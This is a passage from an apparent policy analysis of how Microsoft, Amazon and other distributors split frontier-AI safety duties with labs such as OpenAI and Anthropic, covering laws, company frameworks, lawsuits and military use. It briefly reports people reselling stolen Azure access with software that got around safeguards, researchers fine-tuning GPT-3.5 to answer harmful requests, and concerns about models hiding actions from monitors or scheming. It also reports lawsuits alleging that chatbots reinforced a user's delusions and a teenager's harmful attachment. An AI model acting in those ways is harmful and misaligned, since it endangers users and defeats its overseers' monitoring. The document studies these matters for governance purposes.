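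Many customers had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed inside that boundary. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that without this guarantee Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". A German user called the change a deal breaker. Healthcare companies had privacy agreements with AWS but not necessarily with Anthropic, so some could not legally send Anthropic patient data. The change took effect at launch, so security teams had no time to prepare.

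By the fall, Amazon had stopped sharing the data and was doing the human review itself. Anthropic still made the review a condition of access, so it decided how closely Amazon had to monitor the model's use. This division of work seems reasonable, although Anthropic must now trust Amazon's reviewers to notice attacks on a model that Amazon did not build.

Anthropic's next compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, gives customers more control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a bank can keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records across many sessions and send any warnings to the bank, whose staff investigate. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks.

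This should work well against a dishonest employee or a thief using the bank's account, because the bank wants to catch both. It would work badly if the customer's managers were behind the misuse, since the warning would go to them. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which customers are eligible. Its *Covered Models* adds that the real-time classifiers still apply and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

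The system was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so eligible customers can temporarily use Fable without stored records. On Bedrock, this exemption runs through December 31, 2026. Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule because it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data, but it then suspended the rule for some of its largest customers. Those customers may be unlikely to attack anyone themselves, but their accounts would be especially useful to a thief.

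### Stolen access to Azure

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of people in federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, and used them to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, then resold the access along with software for getting around the safeguards. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

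In this case, selling through a large company probably helped. Microsoft had the server records, a relationship with the customers whose keys the group had stolen, and experienced lawyers who got a court's permission to seize a website the group used. OpenAI's own service would have had no record of these requests, because they went to Microsoft's computers. Still, Microsoft acted after people had made the images, and a lawsuit in Virginia may do little to deter someone in Iran.

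### Military use under two sets of rules

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept (2024). Microsoft promoted OpenAI's models to the US military anyway. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) describes Microsoft's 2023 proposal to use the image generator DALL-E to help build software for military operations. Among other things, Microsoft suggested training battle management systems on pictures DALL-E had made.

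According to The Decoder's *Microsoft proposed using DALL-E to US military last year*, Microsoft said nobody had put the proposal into practice, and OpenAI had no part in presenting it. Windows Central reported that an OpenAI spokesman distanced the company from the plan. But Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI's ban on military use therefore did not necessarily prevent the military from using its models.

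Amazon handles such differences another way. AWS explains that Bedrock customers must obey both the model developer's usage policy and Amazon's own. This gives the lab more say over how people use its model, though Amazon still does most of the enforcing.

OpenAI did not defend its ban very firmly even before it learned of any conflict with Microsoft's sales. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that the company would not answer questions about a military intelligence agency's use of ChatGPT. In August 2024, after OpenAI had removed the ban, Microsoft and the software company Palantir partnered to offer GPT-4 and other services to defense and intelligence agencies on classified systems, according to Fortune (2024).

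OpenAI later dealt with the Pentagon directly. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, it agreed to offer ChatGPT on a military platform although the Pentagon wanted to be free to put it to "all lawful uses". A contract document obtained by The Intercept (2026) describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", but a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's original caution about military use did not last much longer than Google's caution about chatbots. The lab had once banned military use, but by then it was at least discussing a model that would rarely refuse a military user.

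### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A distributor can also be the one that cuts off a military customer. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store a vast number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

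Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also said investigators had relied on Microsoft's business records and not looked at the customer's content.

Microsoft's privacy promises thus limited what both it and the labs could see. Microsoft had a rule against this use and the power to enforce it, but it acted only after journalists told it where to look. It could then withdraw the storage as well as the AI, whereas a lab could at most have withdrawn its model, leaving the recordings in place.

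### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic insisted on limits for a government customer. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of what followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

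Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, Microsoft kept Claude in its workplace software, GitHub and Foundry for everyone except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also kept selling it for other work, and Amazon offered to help defense customers switch to other models on its cloud. The distributors neither dropped Anthropic nor enforced its limits against the Pentagon. They could sell the military another lab's model, so they lost much less from Anthropic's refusal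 than Anthropic did. Some contractors were in the same position. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier (Fortune, 2026).

The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering its options, including further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

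Huamani reports that the majority in Washington thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Selling through a distributor removes part of that danger. If Anthropic cannot reach the copies of Claude that Amazon runs, it cannot secretly alter them during a military operation. It could still train the next version to refuse certain tasks, and Amazon could not easily reverse that.

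The same separation would make Anthropic's limits hard to enforce. If Anthropic cannot see what an agency asks Claude to do on Amazon's cloud, it has to rely on the agency's assurances, Amazon's monitoring or refusals it has trained into the model. Other parts of the government still remained customers. AWS added Claude Fable 5.1 to its cloud for US government work in September, the month of the appeals ruling (AWS, 2026).

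## How law, contracts and company policies divide responsibility

Microsoft and Amazon can see much more of how customers use a model on Azure or Bedrock than the labs can. But the main laws on frontier AI place most duties on whoever trained the model. A distributor takes on those duties only if it trains a large model itself or changes another company's model very heavily. Microsoft's internal policy now divides responsibility in almost the same way.

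### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives companies duties according to their role. The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. OpenAI is therefore the provider of its GPT models, even when a European customer rents one from Microsoft. Microsoft is the provider of Copilot, which the Act treats separately as an AI system with a model inside it. An insurer whose staff use Copilot is a deployer.

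The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, summarize their training data and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These rules have covered new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

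A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their largest models for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, and Meta refused. But each company's commitment covers only the models it provides, so Microsoft did not agree to assess OpenAI's models this way by signing.

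Microsoft's duties for Copilot are lighter. For example, it must make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. It would have more duties if it designed the product for a use that the Act considers high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A deployer's main duties also come from high-risk uses. Neither Microsoft nor the insurer has to find out whether the model inside Copilot could help someone build a weapon.

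Apple's position is less clear. If Apple puts a model based on Google's Gemini on the market under its own name, it might count as the provider under the words "has it developed". That would depend on how much of the work Google did for Apple and how the two companies offer the result.

Outsourcing also reduces the maximum fine, because the fine depends on the provider's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so it could owe about $1 billion. Microsoft's revenue is roughly ten times as large, so it could owe more than $10 billion for the same breach involving its own model. The fine would be the same share of each company's revenue, but the harm to the public doesn't depend on the size of the company that trained the model.

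The duty to report incidents is hard to meet when customers use a lab's models through another company's cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic must keep track of serious incidents involving their models, but they cannot read customers' prompts on Azure or Bedrock. Under the Code, labs should give the companies that use their models a way to report problems, but this helps only if those companies use it.

### The one-third rule

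A company that fine-tunes another developer's model is a modifier. If every small change made the modifier a provider, thousands of ordinary businesses would need to write the documentation that the Act requires of OpenAI. In July 2025 the European Commission therefore published guidelines with a rule of thumb. A modifier becomes the provider of the altered model if

computing used for the change > ⅓ × computing used for the original model

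Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 5×10²⁵ operations, and Microsoft fine-tunes it with 10²⁴. Microsoft has used

10²⁴ ÷ (5×10²⁵) = 0.02, or 2 percent

of the original amount, so it does not become the provider. The line is at about 1.7×10²⁵ operations, nearly 17 times what Microsoft used.

Labs rarely publish how much computing they used, so a modifier may not know where the line is. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the line at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3×10²⁴. Microsoft's 10²⁴ would still fall below that. But a modifier that used 5×10²⁴ would be over it, even though it had used only 10 percent of what the lab actually used. A lab's secrecy can therefore give its customers extra legal duties. Microsoft is probably in a better position than most modifiers, because it has rights to OpenAI's weights and some of its confidential research methods.

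The rule is easy to apply, and it spares companies that make harmless changes, such as teaching a model their customer service style. Its weakness is that the computing power used to change a model doesn't show how dangerous the change is. In 2023, academic researchers got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which cost less than 20 cents. That took far less computing power than the rule's threshold, a third of what was used to train the original model.

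Small changes can also make a model safer. Microsoft trained its own copy of GPT-4 with human feedback, almost certainly using far less than a third of the computing power OpenAI had used. If Microsoft did the same today, OpenAI would still be the only provider under the rule, even though Microsoft had changed how the model behaved.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of companies they control or that control them, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic both exceed that amount without counting their partners' revenue.

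A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. This duty would cover an accident like the Hugging Face break-in better than any product rule could. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

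Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it focuses on large developers, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

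Neither state treats a company as a frontier developer just because it sells someone else's model. Amazon can sell every bank in California access to Claude without having to publish a risk assessment of the model. This is partly sensible, because Anthropic has already had to publish one, and a second from a company that knows the model less well might add little. But the labs' reports do not have to cover what Amazon's monitoring finds.

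A company that fine-tunes a very large model can reach California's threshold before Europe's. If a lab trained a model with 6×10²⁶ operations, another company could fine-tune it with almost 2×10²⁶ before Europe's one-third rule made that company a provider. The company would have passed California's 10²⁶ threshold at about half that amount. Very few companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, could afford so much fine-tuning.

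### Microsoft's two frameworks

Microsoft has changed its own rules to match these laws. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), published in February of that year, covered any model that its teams were optimizing for frontier capabilities or that Microsoft otherwise expected to have them. It also covered any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (OpenAI later gave its own legal framework the same name.)

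Microsoft first screens a covered model with difficult tests of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it for specific dangers. Testers may fine-tune the model or give it tools to find out how much an attacker could get it to do. They rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft can release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards lower the rating to medium or low. Executives make the final decision, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough.

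Microsoft's revised framework (2026) uses a legal test to decide which models it covers, replacing the earlier test based on what Microsoft expected from a model. It covers any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It also covers any model, from Microsoft or another developer, that Microsoft "substantially fine-tunes", which it defines as using more than a third of the computing used to train the base model. When that original amount is unknown, Microsoft uses the same threshold as the European guidelines, a third of 10²⁵ operations.

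The change broadened Microsoft's framework in some ways. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, so Microsoft now has to screen some models below its old 10²⁶ trigger. Microsoft also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, which were previously weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. But it has not set danger levels for either addition and says its methods for both are still under study.

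In other ways the framework became looser. Microsoft used to promise a new in-depth assessment at least every six months. It now repeats that assessment only if something has materially changed the model's risk, such as letting customers fine-tune it, though it still repeats the initial screening every six months. It reviews the framework itself every year instead of every six months. A model that is unusually capable for its size could have qualified under the old test, which was based on Microsoft's expectations, but might fall outside the legal definitions.

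It is unclear whether the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework covered OpenAI's models. "Any model" that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities would literally include a new GPT model, but most of the document concerned "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" and the infrastructure on which Microsoft would train them. The 2026 version is similarly ambiguous, since a new GPT model clearly falls under the laws it lists. But if Microsoft already screened every frontier model it obtained from another developer, it would not need a special rule for the ones it fine-tunes heavily. The more natural reading is that the framework covers models for which Microsoft itself has legal duties.

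On that reading, responsibility falls roughly as follows.

| What happens to the model | Who has the frontier duties in the EU | Who has them in California, and soon in New York | Does Microsoft's framework apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains it and Microsoft sells it unchanged | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Microsoft fine-tunes it with 2 percent of the original computing | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
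| Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third | Microsoft for the altered model, OpenAI for the original | OpenAI, and Microsoft too if it used more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| Microsoft trains its own model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Microsoft | Microsoft | Yes |

### What Microsoft leaves to OpenAI

Microsoft examines OpenAI's models before selling them. It says its wider AI governance program covers every model it develops or deploys, and its central AI Red Team tested every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI service in 2024. The framework does not prevent Microsoft from testing a GPT model the same way it tests its own.

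Microsoft has promised in its framework that, for a model it trained, it would look for dangerous abilities with the best available methods, rate them, reduce high ratings and have executives approve the evidence. The framework doesn't require any of this for an unchanged GPT model. The Red Team might discover that the model can write malware, but no published rule would then oblige Microsoft to rate that ability or keep the model off Azure.

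GPT-6 Astra shows how much this could matter. Microsoft rates a model critical for cyberattacks if the model helps a skilled, well-funded attacker carry out novel and effective attacks on hardened targets. Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network, so if Microsoft had trained Astra, it would probably have rated the model critical. Microsoft could then have released Astra only after finding that safeguards had reduced the risk to medium or low. OpenAI's framework doesn't set a risk level that safeguards must reach and leaves the decision to judgment.

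Microsoft's standard isn't necessarily stricter in practice, because "medium" is also a matter of judgment and Microsoft's executives would be judging a product they wanted to sell. But a second company applying its own standard might catch a mistake, which was part of the reason for the Deployment Safety Board. If Microsoft relies on OpenAI's rating, it loses that second check.

Both companies could most easily miss a danger when Microsoft moderately fine-tunes an OpenAI model. OpenAI assesses the model it trained. If Microsoft then fine-tunes it with 2 percent of the computing used to train it and connects it to a company's email and files, neither the one-third rule nor Microsoft's framework requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Microsoft's product review would still apply, and it might well notice if the model had become more willing to help criminals, but its testers would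 be less likely to notice if the model had become better at hiding its actions from a monitor.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

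Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed on it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, recounts reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated a draft beforehand. The one-page text had no penalties or timetable. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon had joined by early December, when The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* listed the same six companies.

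At a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies each pledged to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

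Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, which matters less for the models they buy than for the ones they build. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so an auditor should look at how those labs manage the safety of GPT and Claude wherever customers use them. The accord does not commit Microsoft or Amazon to an audit of their own models, or of the monitoring they do for the labs on Azure and Bedrock.

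Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their AI before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Under these agreements too, developers submit their own models, but distributors don't have to submit products they build on another company's model.

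### What the indemnities cover

Contracts can move the cost of a failure from one company to another, and AI companies' best-known promises to cover such costs concern copyright. When Microsoft agreed in 2023 to defend customers sued over what Copilot wrote, it took on a risk that came largely from OpenAI's choice of training data. Anthropic took on the equivalent risk for its own model when it extended its copyright protection to customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock.

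Microsoft's conditions for legal protection affect safety a little. To qualify, companies that build their own software on Azure's OpenAI models must use safeguards that Microsoft specifies, test the result and keep the records in case someone sues. Companies that want the protection therefore have a financial reason to test their software, though mainly for its tendency to copy protected work.

These promises do not help someone a chatbot has harmed. A copyright indemnity protects the business customer against claims by copyright owners, and a grieving family is not a party to the contract. Microsoft and OpenAI may have agreed privately on which of them would pay if a family won a case about Copilot, but the family could normally still sue both, and the companies would have to divide the damages between themselves afterwards.

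### The case against Google over Character.AI

Courts have had to decide how far responsibility extends beyond the company that runs a chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Google had never owned Character.AI, but it had supplied the startup with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the startup's technology and rehired both founders.

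According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI argued in its motion to dismiss that the First Amendment barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to accept at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech and let most of the case go ahead.

She also allowed claims against Google, including that it had helped make part of a defective product and had knowingly assisted Character.AI. Garcia's lawyers relied partly on Google's earlier view that the founders' chatbot technology was too risky to release. Google's caution about LaMDA had kept a chatbot off the market for a time, but it later became evidence that Google had understood the danger when it did business with a less cautious startup.

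This ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove her claims but did not decide whether they were true. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether a large company is responsible for a startup's chatbot when the company supplies the computing, licenses the technology and knows the risks.

### The claims against Microsoft over GPT-4o

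Microsoft faces a related claim over ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in their Connecticut home, after months of conversations in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Adams' estate sued in San Francisco that December. *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (Courthouse News, 2025) lists OpenAI, Sam Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI employees and investors as defendants. The suit was the first to blame OpenAI for a homicide, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

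The estate accuses Microsoft of more than owning part of OpenAI. It alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to the complaint as quoted in Fortune (2025). It also argues that Microsoft profited from selling the model and is liable for harm it could have foreseen.

Some public evidence supports parts of this. OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o's catastrophic risks into about a week, and in the model's system card it thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". But the tests covered dangers such as help with weapons, so extending them might not have revealed that long conversations could feed a user's delusions. The acknowledgment shows that Microsoft worked on the release, but not what its teams knew about the testing schedule or whether they could have stopped the release. If the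 Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-4o, the board's records would be the obvious place to look for answers.

Other families have sued OpenAI without naming Microsoft. In the *First Amended Complaint* over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, his parents sued OpenAI, Altman and up to ten unnamed investors. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI's operations as "powered by Microsoft Corporation" but names only OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants. Suing Microsoft adds a much richer defendant, but the family then has to prove what a second company knew and did.

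None of these claims has established that Microsoft is liable. In February 2026 the San Francisco court combined twelve cases about ChatGPT, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the defendants as OpenAI and Microsoft, so the claims against Microsoft were still pending then.

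If Microsoft loses because it took part in reviewing GPT-4o, other partners may conclude that they are legally safer not reviewing a lab's models. A distributor that never asked about the tests would be harder to accuse of knowing they were too short. This would be bad for safety, but it isn't inevitable. A partner that tested a model properly and objected in writing would have good evidence for its defense. A partner would have the most to fear if it joined a review, learned of a problem and let the release go ahead anyway.

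The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, reduces this incentive for companies that sell AI products under their own names. It treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the maker was careless. If a defect in a GPT model made Copilot unsafe and injured someone, Microsoft could be liable as the maker of Copilot and OpenAI as the maker of a component. The injured person could claim the full amount from either. Microsoft would therefore gain nothing by remaining ignorant of the model's faults, at least in its own products. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, with Microsoft as an investor and supplier, so a court would still have to decide how much Microsoft's involvement mattered there.

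## How incumbents handled safety when they built their own frontier models

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have all trained large models of their own, and these cases are the closest available evidence of what Microsoft might have done if it had built GPT-4 itself. The companies' responsible-AI reviewers mostly don't make the final decision on such models. All four companies have separate rules for catastrophic risk, and at Google and Meta, which explain their approvals in the most detail, the part of the company that builds the model also approves its release.

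The idea for these rules came from the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023, and Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to do so, in May 2024, according to a newsletter critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, all four incumbents promised governments they would publish such rules before the next major summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that February, just before the summit opened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that twelve of these policies share many features, including capability thresholds. The incumbents probably would not have written theirs so soon without the labs' example and a public deadline.

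### Google's framework and the approval of Gemini

Google trains its Gemini models at Google DeepMind, which began as an independent lab that Google bought in 2014. The lab's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. A model would reach the highest level for AI research if it could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. The 2026 version also added some lower levels, including one for a model so stealthy and so aware of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

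Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level because a model might otherwise cross the critical level between two full assessments. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and writes a response plan. It may decide that the model is still far from the critical level and move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too low, but it would also suit a company that wanted to release a model quickly.

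If a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google gives no number for acceptable risk. If another company already offers an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may also conclude that releasing its own would add little danger. OpenAI's similar clause requires a public announcement and stronger protection than the rival's, but Google's requires neither.

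The framework leaves the final decision to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, while central risk experts and other forums review the products built on them. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on long-term risks. Google has therefore divided the work internally much as outsourcing divided it between OpenAI and Microsoft, except that one chief executive can settle a disagreement. According to the newsletter critique, the framework's new governance section is "thin" and Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

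In April 2024, Google moved the responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. In 2026, it moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

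Neither DeepMind nor global affairs is an ideal place for reviewers, since DeepMind's managers want to release models and global affairs staff are responsible for defending the company. Google could make both moves by itself, whereas OpenAI's managers could not have reorganized Microsoft's reviewers. This is one advantage of having the second set of reviewers at another company.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

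On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document that normally describes its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at the Seoul summit. In Seoul, Google had agreed to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

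Tulsee Doshi, who led Gemini's product team, said that Google had already run safety tests, that the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish the model card when the model was ready for full release. But Google had by then offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME, so the release exposed the public to much the same risk as an ordinary launch.

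Google published a model card 22 days after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the card included only a brief section on safety. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its tests, or that it might have a policy of withholding results until a model's full release. Doshi's statement and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) both support the second explanation. In the card, Google promises one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available. Bankston worried that Google might then publish nothing separate on fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original.

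On April 28, Google added a 17-page document in which it reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. If that was right, the delay probably did little harm, but for more than a month outsiders had to take Google's word that the improvements weren't dangerous.

In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". The letter asked Google to name its outside testers and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* adds that Google's first card did not mention external testing and later reports did not name the testers.

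Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, "undergo rigorous safety checks", including tests by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. However, it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after its March 25 launch. This seems more serious than the late paperwork, because testers who find a problem after launch can ask for a fix but can no longer prevent the release.

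Google did better with its next major model. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) with the launch in November 2025, gave the UK institute early access and named three of the independent firms that had tested the model. The criticism may have helped, as may the EU's rules for new general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August.

Buying from a lab would not have guaranteed prompt safety reports either. OpenAI took the same 22 days to publish one for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, in early 2025, and it declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

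### Meta's framework and its automated product reviews

Meta had a stronger reason than Google to finish its tests before a release, because it published the weights of its Llama models and could not recall them. Yet its model card for Llama 4, published in April 2025, was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticized it too.

Meta's written safety policy has since become much more thorough. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Testers first examine a version of the model without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate the danger as critical, high, or moderate or lower. Meta adds safeguards, assesses the remaining danger and publishes a preparedness report, which must cover dangerous abilities and undesirable behavior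 such as scheming.

Meta also applies the framework to trials in which only a small percentage of a product's users get a new model. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta must do a preliminary assessment before the trial. A rule like this would have covered Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. Google's framework is looser on this point, with an exception that can allow low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment.

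The weak point in Meta's framework is that the Chief AI Officer both approves releases and leads the division that builds the models. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who manages the assessments, works under the Chief AI Officer. Meta has a compliance group that periodically checks how teams manage risk, and its board oversees compliance more generally. But the framework does not require anyone outside the Chief AI Officer's chain of command to agree before Meta releases a frontier model.

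Muse Spark was the first model Meta released under the new rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use in the Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the framework and the report together on April 8, though Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* described the report as still to come. Meta then assessed a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and found it stayed within the same risk levels. This check was sensible because a group of agents may be able to do something that one cannot.

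Meta's next model was more dangerous. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) rated its risk as high before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that several layers of protection had reduced every risk to moderate or lower. OpenAI uses a similar process for models rated High, and both processes depend equally on whether the company's own testers have judged the safeguards correctly.

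While Meta was building up its frontier rules, it was reportedly relying less on people for ordinary product review. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Human reviewers previously had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated issues. But according to internal documents seen by NPR, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

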